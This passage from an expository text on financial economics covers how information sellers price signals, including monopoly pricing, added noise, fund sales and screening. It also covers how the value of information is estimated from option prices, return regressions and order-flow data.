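Each speculator does better with the signal whatever the other does, so both take it and get 0.35, although they would get 0.55 if neither took it. Only the speculators face this dilemma. The noise traders again gain from the signal, because their average loss falls from 2 to 1 per trader when everyone is informed.

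Allen's *The Social Value of Asymmetric Information* also finds that more informative prices can leave everybody worse off. It shows that a tax on gathering information, returned to traders as a lump sum, can make everyone better off than if nobody were informed, so banning the signal may not be the best answer.

He and colleagues get a similar improvement without a tax by changing how traders pay. A trader chooses a probability $p$ of seeing the signal and pays an amount proportional to $p^2$. With a fixed fee, the share of buyers adjusts until the fee uses up the whole benefit of being informed. When the payment is proportional to $p^2$, each increase in $p$ costs more than the last, so the trader stops when a slightly higher chance is no longer worth the extra money, and she keeps the surplus on the chance she has already bought.

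Suppose the variance of supply is 0.025 and the cost of information leads every trader to choose a 5% chance of seeing the signal. Being certain to see it would be worth 0.323 to a trader. The 5% chance is worth 0.014 to her, and she pays 0.007 for it. After this cost, her prospects from trading are worth 0.0264, up from 0.0244 if nobody could buy information.

The gain depends on low noise. With the other parameters at 1, a small chance of being informed raises traders' welfare only if the variance of supply is below about 0.09. Above that, a speculator loses more from other traders being informed than she gains from her own chance of seeing the signal. *The social value of information uncertainty* (He, Shi and Tolotti, 2025), a later version in which traders have their own risks to hedge, finds that the improvement can be significant when those risks are small and traders have little need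 to share them.

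## Judging what a seller can charge

Grossman and Stiglitz take the fee for the signal as given. If only one seller owns the signal, he sets the fee, and the most he can charge an investor is the indifference price. Jaimungal and Shi interpret their indifference price as the highest fee an information agency could charge.

The seller can collect the most the investor would pay only if he knows that amount, can make her a final offer and has no competitors, and if she cannot resell the signal. In the opening example, that amount is \$14.40. A copy costs the seller almost nothing, so both sides gain from any fee between zero and \$14.40. If they bargain and split the gain equally, she pays \$7.20. If a second seller, or a buyer who resells, offers the same signal, the sellers can undercut each other until the fee is close to zero.

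Sellers can charge more when their signals differ. In the normal example, each analyst's forecast was worth 3.29 alone, and the two together were worth 5.22. A firm that owned both could charge 5.22. If the analysts compete, each can charge only the 1.93 that one forecast adds to the other, which leaves the investor with about 1.4 of the combined value.

*Open data and financial market quality* examines China's 2023 antitrust action against a monopoly in bond-market data. Bond pricing became more efficient afterwards, but turnover fell. The paper's explanation for the fall is that competing vendors also sell information about other traders' orders, which makes it riskier to offer to trade.

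### How many traders to sell to

When a monopolist sells a signal to a whole market, each sale makes the asset's price more informative, which reduces what each trader will pay for the signal. If he sells to a fraction $\lambda$ of traders at $c(\lambda)$, the most that each will pay, his revenue per trader in the market is $\lambda\,c(\lambda)$.

Suppose that $a$ and the variances of the signal and the residual are all 1, as before, but the variance of supply is only 0.1. Then

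$$\lambda\,c(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{0.1}{\lambda^2+0.1}\Big).$$

| Share who buy | Most each will pay | Revenue per trader in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.323 | 0.032 |
| 20% | 0.269 | 0.054 |
| 38% | 0.171 | 0.065 |
| 60% | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| 100% | 0.044 | 0.044 |

At a posted fee of 0.171, only about 38% of traders choose to buy, but the seller earns about 50% more than by selling to everyone.

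The seller sells to more traders when supply is noisier. The best share of traders to sell to is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of supply, so he sells to all of them once the variance of supply reaches about 0.69.

This plan works only if buyers believe that he will stop at 38%. After collecting 0.171 from each of them, he could earn more by offering the signal to the remaining traders at a lower fee. A buyer who expects him to do this before trading begins will pay no more than 0.044. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) argue in *Data sales and data dilution* that this problem leaves even a data monopolist with little pricing power. A contract that forbids further sales is hard to enforce, since the seller can rename the data or add a little noise and sell it as a new product.

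Subscriptions help because the customer pays again each period. If the seller dilutes the data by taking on more customers, he loses revenue himself, because existing subscribers will pay less from then on. Liu and colleagues collected details of more than 3,000 products on Datarade, an online data marketplace. Over 80% were available by subscription and 64% for a one-time fee, with many sellers offering both. Older and better-funded sellers were more likely to use subscriptions, as the model predicts for firms that don't urgently need cash. Liu and colleagues infer that at least half of data providers have significant pricing power. The form of payment seems weak evidence for this, because a subscription is also the obvious way to sell data that needs regular updates. Their model is also about firms that use data to cut production costs, not investors, although in both settings data is worth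 less when others have it.

### Why a seller may add noise

The seller can also limit what the asset's price reveals by making the signal less accurate. Admati and Pfleiderer analysed this strategy in 1986, and *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets* (García and Urošević, 2004) restates and extends their model. The seller adds a separately drawn error to each buyer's copy of the signal. These errors cancel out when traders' orders are added together, so they don't affect the asset's price. But each buyer trades more cautiously because she knows her copy is inaccurate.

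We can work out the best amount of noise in our example. Suppose everyone buys, and let $b$ be the number of units by which a trader raises her demand when her copy of the signal rises by 1 and the asset's price stays the same. The price then reveals the signal with an error of variance $\sigma_x^2/b^2$. Repeating the earlier comparison of variances gives the most each trader will pay:

$$c = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{a\,b}{1/\sigma_s^2 + b^2/\sigma_x^2}\Big).$$

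The numerator rises with $b$ because a more accurate copy leads to more trading, and the denominator rises because the price reveals more. The fee is highest at $b = \sigma_x/\sigma_s$, or 0.316 in the example. Traders with the undistorted signal would have a $b$ of 1, so the seller adds noise until $b$ falls to 0.316.

| Variance of the error in each copy | Fee when everyone buys | Price informativeness |
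|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.70 |
| 0.72 | 0.073 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.07 |

The seller earns 0.073 per trader by adding the best amount of noise to the signal, more than the 0.065 he earns by selling the exact signal to 38% of traders. Restricting the number of buyers as well as adding noise would reduce his revenue.

Each buyer's copy of the signal has to contain a separate error. If every copy contains the same error, the asset's price reveals much of what is in the copy, so the copy adds less to what a trader can learn for free. The best shared error raises the revenue from selling to everyone only slightly, from 0.044 to 0.050, which is less than the seller would earn by selling the exact signal to 38% of traders. Separate errors carry a different risk for the seller, because buyers can average out the noise by comparing their copies.

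The seller should leave the signal undistorted if price informativeness would be 0.5 or less with everyone informed. In the example, this requires a supply variance of at least 1. The market we used to illustrate Grossman and Stiglitz's model was at this threshold, so a monopolist would sell the undistorted signal to everyone for 0.203.

In García and Urosević's version, the seller knows the asset's value exactly and always adds noise, because otherwise the price would reveal that value. If the value has a variance of 1, their proposition gives the best precision for each copy (1 divided by the variance of its error) as $1/(a\sigma_x)$, but maximising their own expression for revenue gives $a\sigma_x$. The second result also makes more sense, because noisier supply hides more of the signal and so lets the seller offer more accurate copies.

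García and Urošević show that the seller's strategy changes if random supply grows more slowly than the number of traders, as it does when traders' random sales are independent. With 100 times as many traders, the standard deviation of total supply is then only 10 times as large, which is enough to hide the orders of only 10 times as many informed traders. As the market grows, the seller therefore serves a shrinking share of it, and he sells copies of the lowest accuracy that buyers will accept.

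These results assume that each trader ignores her own effect on the price. In *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, García and Sangiorgi (2011) study traders who account for this effect. The seller then does best either by selling very imprecise information to as many traders as possible, as a newsletter does, or by selling his most precise information to a small number. In the working-paper version, they find that the first strategy is more profitable when there is a lot of noise trading relative to traders' tolerance for risk.

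A seller profits by adding noise because one trader's use of the signal reduces its value to the others. *Information Sale and Competition*, by Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, finds that when customers instead gain from acting alike, the seller should give all of them his most accurate information.

### Selling a fund instead of the signal

The seller can also keep the signal and sell shares in a fund that trades on it. Admati and Pfleiderer (1990), in *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information*, compare this with selling the signal directly. A fund gives the seller more control over how heavily investors trade on the signal. But if he charges the same fee for every share, each investor buys until the next share is just worth the fee, so she keeps the surplus on the earlier shares. With identical investors, the better method depends on how much the asset's price reveals.

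Our example shows both cases. The table gives the seller's best revenue per trader in the market from each method.

| Method | Supply variance 0.1 | Supply variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact signal, best number of buyers | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Separate noise in each copy | 0.073 | 0.203 (no noise added) |
| Fund with the same fee for every share | 0.092 | 0.134 |
| Fund sold as one package per investor | 0.120 | 0.241 |

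A direct sale earns more than the fund with a fee per share when supply varies a lot, because control then matters less and the seller can charge each investor her full indifference price. The fund earns more when supply varies little, which is when control matters most.

In the last row, the seller offers each investor a fixed number of shares for a single fee, so he controls her trading and takes the whole surplus. This agrees with Admati and Pfleiderer's finding that a fund is always more profitable if the seller can use any pricing scheme. Their result may not hold if investors have different private information and there are several risky assets.

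*Information acquisition and mutual funds* uses the same idea to explain why mutual funds exist, with informed managers who compete for investors. Yet brokers still sell research directly. Cheynel and Levine suggest that some of this research concerns what uninformed traders are about to buy or sell, not the asset's value.

### When the buyer can't check the signal

So far, we have assumed that buyers know exactly how accurate the signal is. A real buyer usually cannot inspect a signal first, since she could then leave without paying. This is Arrow's information paradox. Leppälä argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that demand for undisclosed information is still defined, contrary to a common reading of the paradox. A buyer can tell in advance whether the information would be relevant to her. She doesn't know whether the seller can obtain it and will report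 it truthfully, but she can include both doubts in her reservation price.

The adjustment can be large. In the opening example, the investor who starts with even odds would pay \$14.40 for a signal that is right 75% of the time. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the seller is only guessing, she should treat the signal as right 62.5% of the time, and the most she would pay falls to \$3.23.

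An honest seller might offer to be paid by results, for example by receiving \$55 if his forecast is right and paying \$55 if it is wrong. Someone who is guessing would break even on average, so a risk-averse guesser would not offer these terms. An honest seller gains \$27.50 on average. If his risk aversion $a$ is also 0.01, the contract is worth about \$14.40 to him after allowing for risk.

A contract might pay a seller \$55 if his forecast is right and charge him \$55 if it is wrong. He could make the same bet himself by buying or shorting 2.75 units of an asset that gains or loses \$20. If he can already trade freely, the contract adds nothing, so he will want better terms, such as receiving \$60 for a right forecast and paying \$50 for a wrong one. These terms also attract guessers. A guesser can forecast a rise, short 2.75 units and make \$5 whether the asset rises or falls. In this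 market, payment by results therefore separates honest sellers from guessers only if sellers cannot secretly trade the asset.

With more than two possible outcomes, a contract can pay in ways that holding the asset can't reproduce. In *Contracts to Sell Information*, Allen looks for the best arrangement in a standard two-asset model where anyone can claim to have superior knowledge. He finds that a market for information can exist when buyers can't observe the seller's risk aversion, and that both sides gain from it. In an earlier version, he finds that an informed person always does better by selling the information than by only speculating on it. The seller still can't obtain its full value, because he has to make his claim credible, and an intermediary could capture some of the remainder.

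Buyers should still ask why the seller doesn't simply trade on the signal. Jaimungal and Shi give an innocent reason, that regulations may bar the seller from the market. He may also have little capital or be very risk-averse, in which case the signal is worth more to his customers than to him.

A seller who also trades on the information has a conflict of interest. An investment bank that trades for itself may give clients a deliberately noisy signal, so that their orders reveal less and its own trades remain profitable. Biais and Germain (2002), in *Incentive-Compatible Contracts for the Sale of Information*, recommend that the bank manage a fund for the client and receive more when the fund makes more. The bank then loses money if it trades badly for the client. The best contract also limits the combined size of the fund's trades and the bank's own, so that the asset's price reveals less.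 Total profits are higher than if the bank traded only for itself.

The contract doesn't require the bank to use everything it knows on the client's behalf. An earlier version, *Incentive compatable contracts for the sale of information* (1997), finds that the bank and client together gain from some noise in their orders. It proposes paying the bank with a set of options on the fund's profits, designed so that the bank chooses the right amount of noise.

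### When the seller can't tell buyers apart

A seller who doesn't know each buyer's indifference price can offer several signals at different fees and let buyers choose. This is called *screening*. The cheaper signal has to be poor enough that buyers who would pay a lot don't choose it.

Offering a less accurate signal does not raise the seller's revenue if buyers have constant absolute risk aversion, can trade freely and differ only in their risk aversion $a$. An investor with half the risk aversion will pay twice as much for every signal. Suppose half the buyers would pay \$14.40 for the 75% signal and half would pay \$7.20. The seller earns an average of \$7.20 per buyer whether he charges everyone \$7.20 or charges \$14.40 and sells only to the first group. If he adds a cheaper, less accurate signal for the second group, he has to lower the fee for the 75% signal by enough to keep the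 first group from switching, and this reduction exactly cancels the extra revenue.

Screening can work when buyers have different priors and limited choices. Suppose risk-neutral investors can hold either one unit of the \$100 asset or none. Optimists think it has a 70% chance of rising to \$120, and sceptics think the chance is 40%. Without a signal, optimists hold the unit and sceptics don't. A perfect signal is worth \$6 to an optimist, who expects to avoid a \$20 loss 30% of the time, and \$8 to a sceptic, who expects to make a \$20 gain 40% of the time.

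Suppose 60% of potential buyers are sceptics. If the seller charges a single fee, everyone buys at \$6, but only sceptics buy at \$8, which reduces average revenue per potential buyer from \$6 to \$4.80. The seller can earn more by also offering an alarm that sounds before two out of three falls and never before a rise.

| | Fee | Worth to an optimist | Worth to a sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal | \$8 | \$6 | \$8 |
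| Alarm | \$4 | \$4 | \$4 |

Optimists buy the alarm. Sceptics are indifferent, but they choose the perfect signal if its fee is slightly lower. The seller earns about \$6.40 per buyer. The menu works because the falls the alarm misses matter less to an optimist, who thinks falls are rare, than to a sceptic, who would buy the asset whenever the alarm stayed silent.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018) studied the general problem, in which the seller doesn't know what buyers already believe. They proved that the most profitable menu always includes a fully informative signal, as it does here. Hoxha (2024) asks when consultants can capture the full value of their expertise, given that they may also not know which kind a client needs. In *Selling Information in Games with Externalities* (2025), the seller also competes with the buyer, so the fee has to cover what the seller loses by making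 a rival better informed.

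## Estimating the value of information from market data

In our examples, we chose how accurate each signal was. An investor offered a real signal has to estimate how much it would improve her forecasts, and a large investor also has to allow for the effect of her orders on the asset's price. Mistakes in either usually make the signal look more valuable than it is.

### Option prices before and after an announcement

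A call option on a share index pays out only if the index ends above a set level. We can compare the prices of options with different levels to work out what investors will pay today for a dollar they receive only if the index ends in a given range. Kadan and Manela (2019) use such prices for the S&P 500 in *Estimating the Value of Information* to measure what investors learn from economic announcements. A dollar is worth more to investors in a crash, so option prices exaggerate the probability of bad outcomes. Kadan and Manela correct for this by scaling up the probabilities of good outcomes until the expected return they imply matches the average return on shares.

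The probabilities just before an announcement are the prior, and those just after it are the posterior. Kadan and Manela then ask what share of her wealth an investor would give up to see the announcement early, while she could still trade at the old prices. With conventional preferences, she would pay 0.03% to 0.05% for a single look. Their 2018 presentation of the paper gives figures for each announcement, using daily option prices from 1996 to 2015:

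| Announcement | Relative risk aversion 10 | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Employment report | 0.054% | 0.565% |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | 0.043% | 0.445% |
| Federal Reserve interest rate decision | 0.035% | 0.341% |
| GDP | 0.034% | 0.364% |

An investor with \$1 million and a risk aversion of 10 would pay \$540 to see one employment report early. With logarithmic utility, which has a risk aversion of 1, she would pay about ten times as much, as we would expect if the price is inversely proportional to risk aversion.

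The preferences Kadan and Manela assume also let an investor enjoy learning something early even if she can't act on it, which ordinary expected utility rules out. They call this the psychic value of information and find that it is minor.

The estimates are probably too high. With daily option prices, the change from prior to posterior includes all the other news of the day and random errors in the prices. Both raise the estimate, because the imagined investor trades on any change in the estimated probabilities, real or not. The estimate for a weekly report on mortgage applications is 0.035%, about the same as for GDP, which suggests that ordinary daily movements account for much of both estimates.

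### Forecasting returns with and without the data

Farboodi, Singal and colleagues (2025), in *Valuing Financial Data*, value a dataset by how much it improves forecasts of returns. They first regress past returns on what the investor already knows, including the asset's current price. Then they add the new data and run the regression again. Let $V_0$ be the variance of the forecast errors from the first regression and $V_1$ the variance from the second. For a single asset with excess return $R$, their formula reduces to

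$$\text{value} = \frac{1}{2a}\,E[R^2]\Big(\frac{1}{V_1} - \frac{1}{V_0}\Big).$$

When returns are hard to predict and the average return is small, this is close to $\frac{1}{2a}\ln(V_0/V_1)$, the price we derived for exponential utility. The two differ because Farboodi and colleagues assume that the investor scores each portfolio by its mean and variance.

The investor doesn't need to know who else has the data to use this method. She measures the return from the asset's current price, so information that other traders have already built into that price no longer helps to forecast the return. If many of them use the same data, $V_1$ will be only slightly below $V_0$.

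Farboodi and colleagues apply this to stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings, using quarterly US data from 1985 to 2019. The investor can trade five portfolios: the S&P 500, large companies, small companies, growth companies (whose shares are expensive relative to their assets) and value companies (whose shares are cheap relative to their assets). If her orders don't move prices, an investor with wealth of \$500,000 would pay \$3,130 a year for the forecasts, and one with \$250 million would pay \$1.06 million a year.

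These figures depend heavily on how Farboodi and colleagues choose $a$. They say that both investors have relative risk aversion of 2, which would normally mean $a = 2/W$. But they choose $a$ to make exponential and power utility equal at the investor's wealth, instead of matching their curvature there. This gives $a = \ln(W)/W$, which implies relative risk aversion of 13 for the smaller investor and 19 for the larger one. This formula would also give a different answer if wealth were measured in cents. With $a = 2/W$, the two values would be about \$20,500 and \$10.3 million.

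### Spurious information

Adding a series to a regression almost always reduces the forecast errors on past data, even if the series is a record of coin tosses. The coefficients are the ones that fit the past data best, and some of that fit is luck. An investor who values the series by the full reduction in errors will overpay for it.

Rice calculates the average size of this error for normally distributed data. The price is the mutual information divided by $a$, so any excess in the estimated mutual information leads to a proportional excess in the price. With $p$ assets, $r$ data series and $n$ observations, the average excess is

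$$B = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{r}\Big[\psi\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{2}\Big) - \psi\Big(\frac{n-p-i+1}{2}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to $\ln x - 1/(2x)$ for large $x$. Rice calls this excess *spurious information*. If there are few assets and series relative to observations, it is about $pr/(2n)$.

The excess doesn't depend on how informative the data really are. The investor can therefore correct her estimate by subtracting $B$, which she can calculate from $p$, $r$ and $n$ alone. (If she also estimates the averages from the data, she should use $n-1$ in place of $n$.)

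In Rice's simulation, five signals contain 0.436 nats of information about five assets, and the investor has 250 observations, about a year of daily data. The uncorrected estimate averages 0.485 nats and rises to 1.494 when Rice adds 80 useless series, while the corrected estimate stays between 0.433 and 0.440. With $a = 0.1$, the signals are worth 4.36, but the padded dataset appears to be worth 14.94 under the uncorrected estimate. A seller could therefore triple a dataset's apparent value by adding useless series.

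Statisticians often deal with noisy estimates by shrinking all correlations towards zero, but this also removes real information. With the 80 useless series included, one standard shrinkage method gives an estimate of 0.004 nats, so the investor would turn down signals that are worth buying. Rice's correction avoids this bias but can't remove the random error, which grows as a seller adds series.

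The correction also works on real returns, which are not normally distributed. Rice compared the returns of eight US industries with those of four others, shifted in time so that the two groups should have been unrelated. The formula predicts 0.0660 nats of spurious information for a year of daily data, and the average estimate was 0.0653. If $a$ is one millionth per dollar, an investor who didn't make the correction would value four worthless series at about \$66,000 on average.

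We can apply the formula roughly to the analysts' forecasts. Farboodi and colleagues use two series to predict five portfolios over 140 quarters, which implies about 0.038 nats of spurious information. Their estimated gain, before they divide by $a$, is 0.082, so nearly half of it may be spurious. They also find that the smaller investor would pay about ten times as much for the data if she traded once a year instead of once a quarter. But the annual estimate uses only 35 observations, which raises the spurious information to about 0.18 nats, or about a third of the estimated gain. (These comparisons are approximate because Farboodi and colleagues estimate variances differently from Rice.)

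### Why knowing tomorrow's price is not worth an infinite sum

If an investor could trade without limit at today's price, it would be worth paying any finite fee for a signal that revealed tomorrow's price exactly. In practice, her orders move the price against her, which limits her gain. The economist Albert Kyle showed how in a 1985 model, which *The Value of Information* restates.

One trader knows the asset's final value. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Market makers see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total. A large net purchase may come from the informed trader, so they raise the price when they see one. The price increase per unit bought is the *price impact* $\kappa$.

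Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the asset's value and $\sigma_x$ the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders. When trading is continuous, Kyle finds that

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \text{expected gain from knowing the value} = \sigma\,\sigma_x.$$

Suppose a share costs \$100, tomorrow's price has a standard deviation of \$2, and the noise traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. The price impact is \$0.00002 per share, so buying 10,000 shares raises the price by 20 cents. If the informed trader knows that the share will end at \$102 and buys 50,000 shares in one order, the price rises to \$101 and she makes \$50,000, but if she buys 100,000, the price rises to \$102 and she makes nothing.

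She does better by buying gradually because she gets the early shares for less. The noise traders also keep pushing the price away from the final value, which gives her more chances to trade. Averaged over everything she might know, her expected gain is \$200,000. In this model she is risk-neutral and can borrow as much as she likes, so only price impact limits her gain. Without noise traders to hide her orders, she would gain nothing.

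Anthropelos and Robertson (2024), in *Strategic Informed Trading and the Value of Private Information*, find that a trader who allows for her price impact also reveals a noisier signal to the market than she would if she ignored it.

### Adjusting the formula for large investors

We can add price impact to the normal model with one change. If the whole order trades at the price it leads to, buying $\phi$ units costs an extra $\kappa\phi^2$. The investor's certainty equivalent after reading the signal is then

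$$W - c + \phi(m-P) - \tfrac12 a\phi^2\Big(\tau^2 + \frac{2\kappa}{a}\Big).$$

Price impact therefore works like additional variance of $2\kappa/a$, with or without the signal. The rest of the derivation goes through as before, the expected return cancels again, and the indifference price is

$$c = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{\sigma^2 + 2\kappa/a}{\tau^2 + 2\kappa/a}.$$

The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which the signal halves a variance of 0.2. The interest rate is zero and $\kappa$ is 0.001.

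| Risk aversion $a$ | Price ignoring price impact | Price allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| 0.01 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| 0.001 | 347 | 23.3 |
| 0.0001 | 3,466 | 24.8 |

As $a$ falls, the first price grows without limit, but the second approaches $(\sigma^2-\tau^2)/(4\kappa)$, which is 25 here. Large investors usually have a low $a$ because they are rich, so the original formula overstates the signal's value most for them. The new formula still assumes that market makers don't know whether she has bought the signal.

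Farboodi and colleagues make a similar adjustment, assuming that trading 2.5% of a share's daily volume moves its price by 0.15%. The table shows the most each investor would pay per year.

| What she buys and trades | \$500,000 investor, no price impact | With price impact | \$250 million investor, no price impact | With price impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecasts, all five portfolios | \$3,130 | \$2,030 | \$1,063,000 | \$129,000 |
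| Analysts' forecasts, S&P 500 only | \$1,000 | \$1,000 | \$340,000 | \$56,000 |
| Analysts' forecasts, growth companies only | \$340 | \$340 | \$116,000 | \$58,000 |
| Analysts' forecasts, value companies only | \$150 | \$150 | \$52,000 | \$11,000 |
| Analysts' forecasts, small companies only | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |
| Perfect forecast of GDP, all five portfolios | \$4,050 | \$4,040 | \$1,374,000 | \$836,000 |

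Price impact cuts the value of the analysts' forecasts by 88% for the larger investor. She would pay 340 times as much as the smaller investor without price impact and 64 times as much with it. The differences between investment styles are less certain, because the estimates for growth and value companies with no price impact are within one and a half standard errors of zero.

It is odd that price impact costs an investor with \$500,000 a third of the data's value. This is probably because the five portfolios overlap. The S&P 500 and the large-company portfolio move almost together, so in the model she takes very large offsetting positions to profit from small differences between them. When she can trade only one portfolio, price impact has no visible effect on what she would pay.

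### Estimating informed traders' gains from their effect on prices

Kyle's expected gain, $\sigma\sigma_x$, depends on the size of noise trading, which nobody can observe directly. But because $\kappa = \sigma/\sigma_x$, the gain also equals $\sigma^2/\kappa$, the variance of the asset's value divided by the price impact, and we can estimate both from market data. Kadan and Manela (2025), in *Liquidity and the strategic value of information*, show that this ratio remains a good approximation when several traders have different, imperfect signals. They find that the true value is between 0.92 and 1 times the ratio, provided the signals are not highly correlated.

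For US shares from 2003 to 2020, the ratio rose most sharply in the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In a crisis, shares become more volatile, which raises the value of information, and harder to trade, which lowers it. For shares, the effect of volatility was larger. Information about large companies is also worth more than information about small ones because, although their shares are less volatile, they are much easier to trade.

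In the corporate bond market, by contrast, crises lower the value of information. Bai, Li and Manela (2023), in *The Value of Data to Fixed Income Investors*, estimate the value of knowing whether a bond will default. It fell from 5 cents per dollar of face value in October 2007 to 3 cents in December 2008, and from 6 cents to 3 cents between January and March 2020. The average corporate bond trades only about six times a month even in normal times, and in both crises bonds became so hard to trade that this lowered the value of information more than higher volatility raised it.

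Bai and colleagues also conclude that trading by bond mutual funds raises the value of information by helping informed traders hide their orders. These funds divide the market at ten years to maturity, so their share of ownership changes abruptly there. The value of information also changes abruptly at that point, although the bonds on either side are otherwise similar.

### Measuring what noise traders lose

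In *The Value of Information* (2026), Kadan and Manela estimate the gains of all informed traders in US shares with fewer assumptions. They mainly assume that market makers break even on average, so informed traders gain what noise traders lose, and that informed traders spread their orders smoothly over time, as in Kyle's model. They don't need to know how many informed traders there are, how good their signals are or how asset values are distributed.

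If noise traders buy $dZ$ shares while the price rises by $dP$, they pay $dP\,dZ$ more than they would have at the price a moment earlier. Their total loss is the sum of these amounts. But the data include only the total order flow $dY$, which also contains the informed traders' orders $dX$.

This turns out not to matter over short intervals. In an interval of length $\Delta t$, a trader who buys smoothly buys an amount proportional to $\Delta t$. Noise traders' net orders and the price both move randomly, by amounts proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. The product of the price change and the noise orders is therefore proportional to $\Delta t$, but the product of the price change and the informed orders is proportional to $\Delta t^{3/2}$, which becomes negligible as the intervals get shorter. We can therefore use total order flow in place of noise orders, and the informed traders' expected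 gain is

$$\Omega = E\int_0^T dP\,dY.$$

To estimate $\Omega$, Kadan and Manela classify each trade as started by a buyer or a seller. For each minute, they multiply the price change by net purchases, which are the shares in buyer-started trades minus the shares in seller-started trades. For example, if the price rises by 10 cents while net purchases are 5,000 shares, that minute contributes \$500. They then add up these amounts for each day.

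The sample covers 8,300 US stocks from September 2003 to December 2024 and leaves out shares priced below \$5. For the average stock, information is worth \$13,700 a day, or \$3.5 million over a year to someone who becomes informed every day. The median is about \$1 million a year. The value more than triples on days when a company announces earnings. It is also higher when there is more informed trading, according to a separate measure trained on trades by company insiders, short sellers and investors building large stakes.

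For all the stocks together, information is worth only 0.04% of their market value per year.

### Why do investors pay so much more in fees?

The economist Kenneth French estimated that from 1980 to 2006, US investors spent 0.67% of the stock market's value each year on trying to beat it. He counted their fees and trading costs, minus what they would have paid to hold the whole market passively. Kadan and Manela extend the series and find an average of 0.50% for their sample period and a total of \$135 billion in 2024. Investors therefore pay more than twelve times what informed traders appear to gain. If investors were paying for information and chose their managers sensibly, the gain should at least cover the fees.

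Some explanations that Kadan and Manela consider would widen the gap. If market makers have market power, they keep part of what noise traders lose. If market makers dislike holding large positions, they move prices in response to orders even when nobody is informed, and the estimate wrongly includes this price movement as a gain from information. If informed traders trade in bursts instead of smoothly, the estimate also includes the price impact of their own orders and is too high.

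Kadan and Manela rule out several other explanations because the estimates already account for them. The estimate of the value of information includes the gains of traders who have only partial information, and of those who use news about one company to trade another's shares. The fee estimate excludes services that passive funds also provide, such as diversification and custody.

Others are too small to matter. Market makers pay brokers for customers' orders, but these payments are less than 0.01% of market value. A manager might trade only when companies announce earnings, but those days make up about 1% of the sample, so the gain would be about 0.0014% of market value per year. Informed traders may also earn more in bad times, when investors value money most. Kadan and Manela calculate that this could raise the value of information to at most 0.08%.

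One explanation remains open, which is that some investors trade on news that the price already reflects, or buy shares just before they fall. These investors lose more than their price impact, and a measure based on what happens within each minute misses the additional loss. A study of Taiwan that Kadan and Manela cite found that individual investors' poor choice of shares cost them 0.6% of market value per year from 1995 to 1999. If American investors made mistakes on that scale, and informed traders collected the losses, the gains would roughly cover the fees. Nobody has a comparable total for the United States, but this explanation seems the most promising.

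Investors may also pay too much for information, as the traders in Page and Siemroth's experimental markets did. But in Sunder's laboratory markets, the fee was close to what the theory predicts. Neither experiment resembles paying a fund manager, whose skill is much harder for a client to judge.

### Why this total is not an indifference price

Kyle's model has one risk-neutral informed trader, so the most she would pay for her information is her expected gain, which is \$200,000 in the example above. In a real market, the 0.04% is the combined gain of everyone who trades on information. A new informed trader would take some of her profits from the others, so neither the total nor an equal share of it is the right price for her. A risk-averse trader would also usually pay less than she expects to gain.

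The total also measures the value of information that traders already use, not the value of a new signal. For the average stock, the correlation between price changes and order flow is only about 0.3, so order flow explains about 9% of the variance of price changes. Much of the rest comes from public news, which can move prices without any trading. Using the ratio of variance to price impact assumes that an informed trader could have known about all of these price changes. With a correlation of 0.3, that ratio is about eleven times the estimate based on noise traders' losses.

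A trader who alone knew tomorrow's closing price would also know the effect of tomorrow's public news. She could make several times \$13,700 a day on the average stock, as long as market makers didn't suspect she existed.
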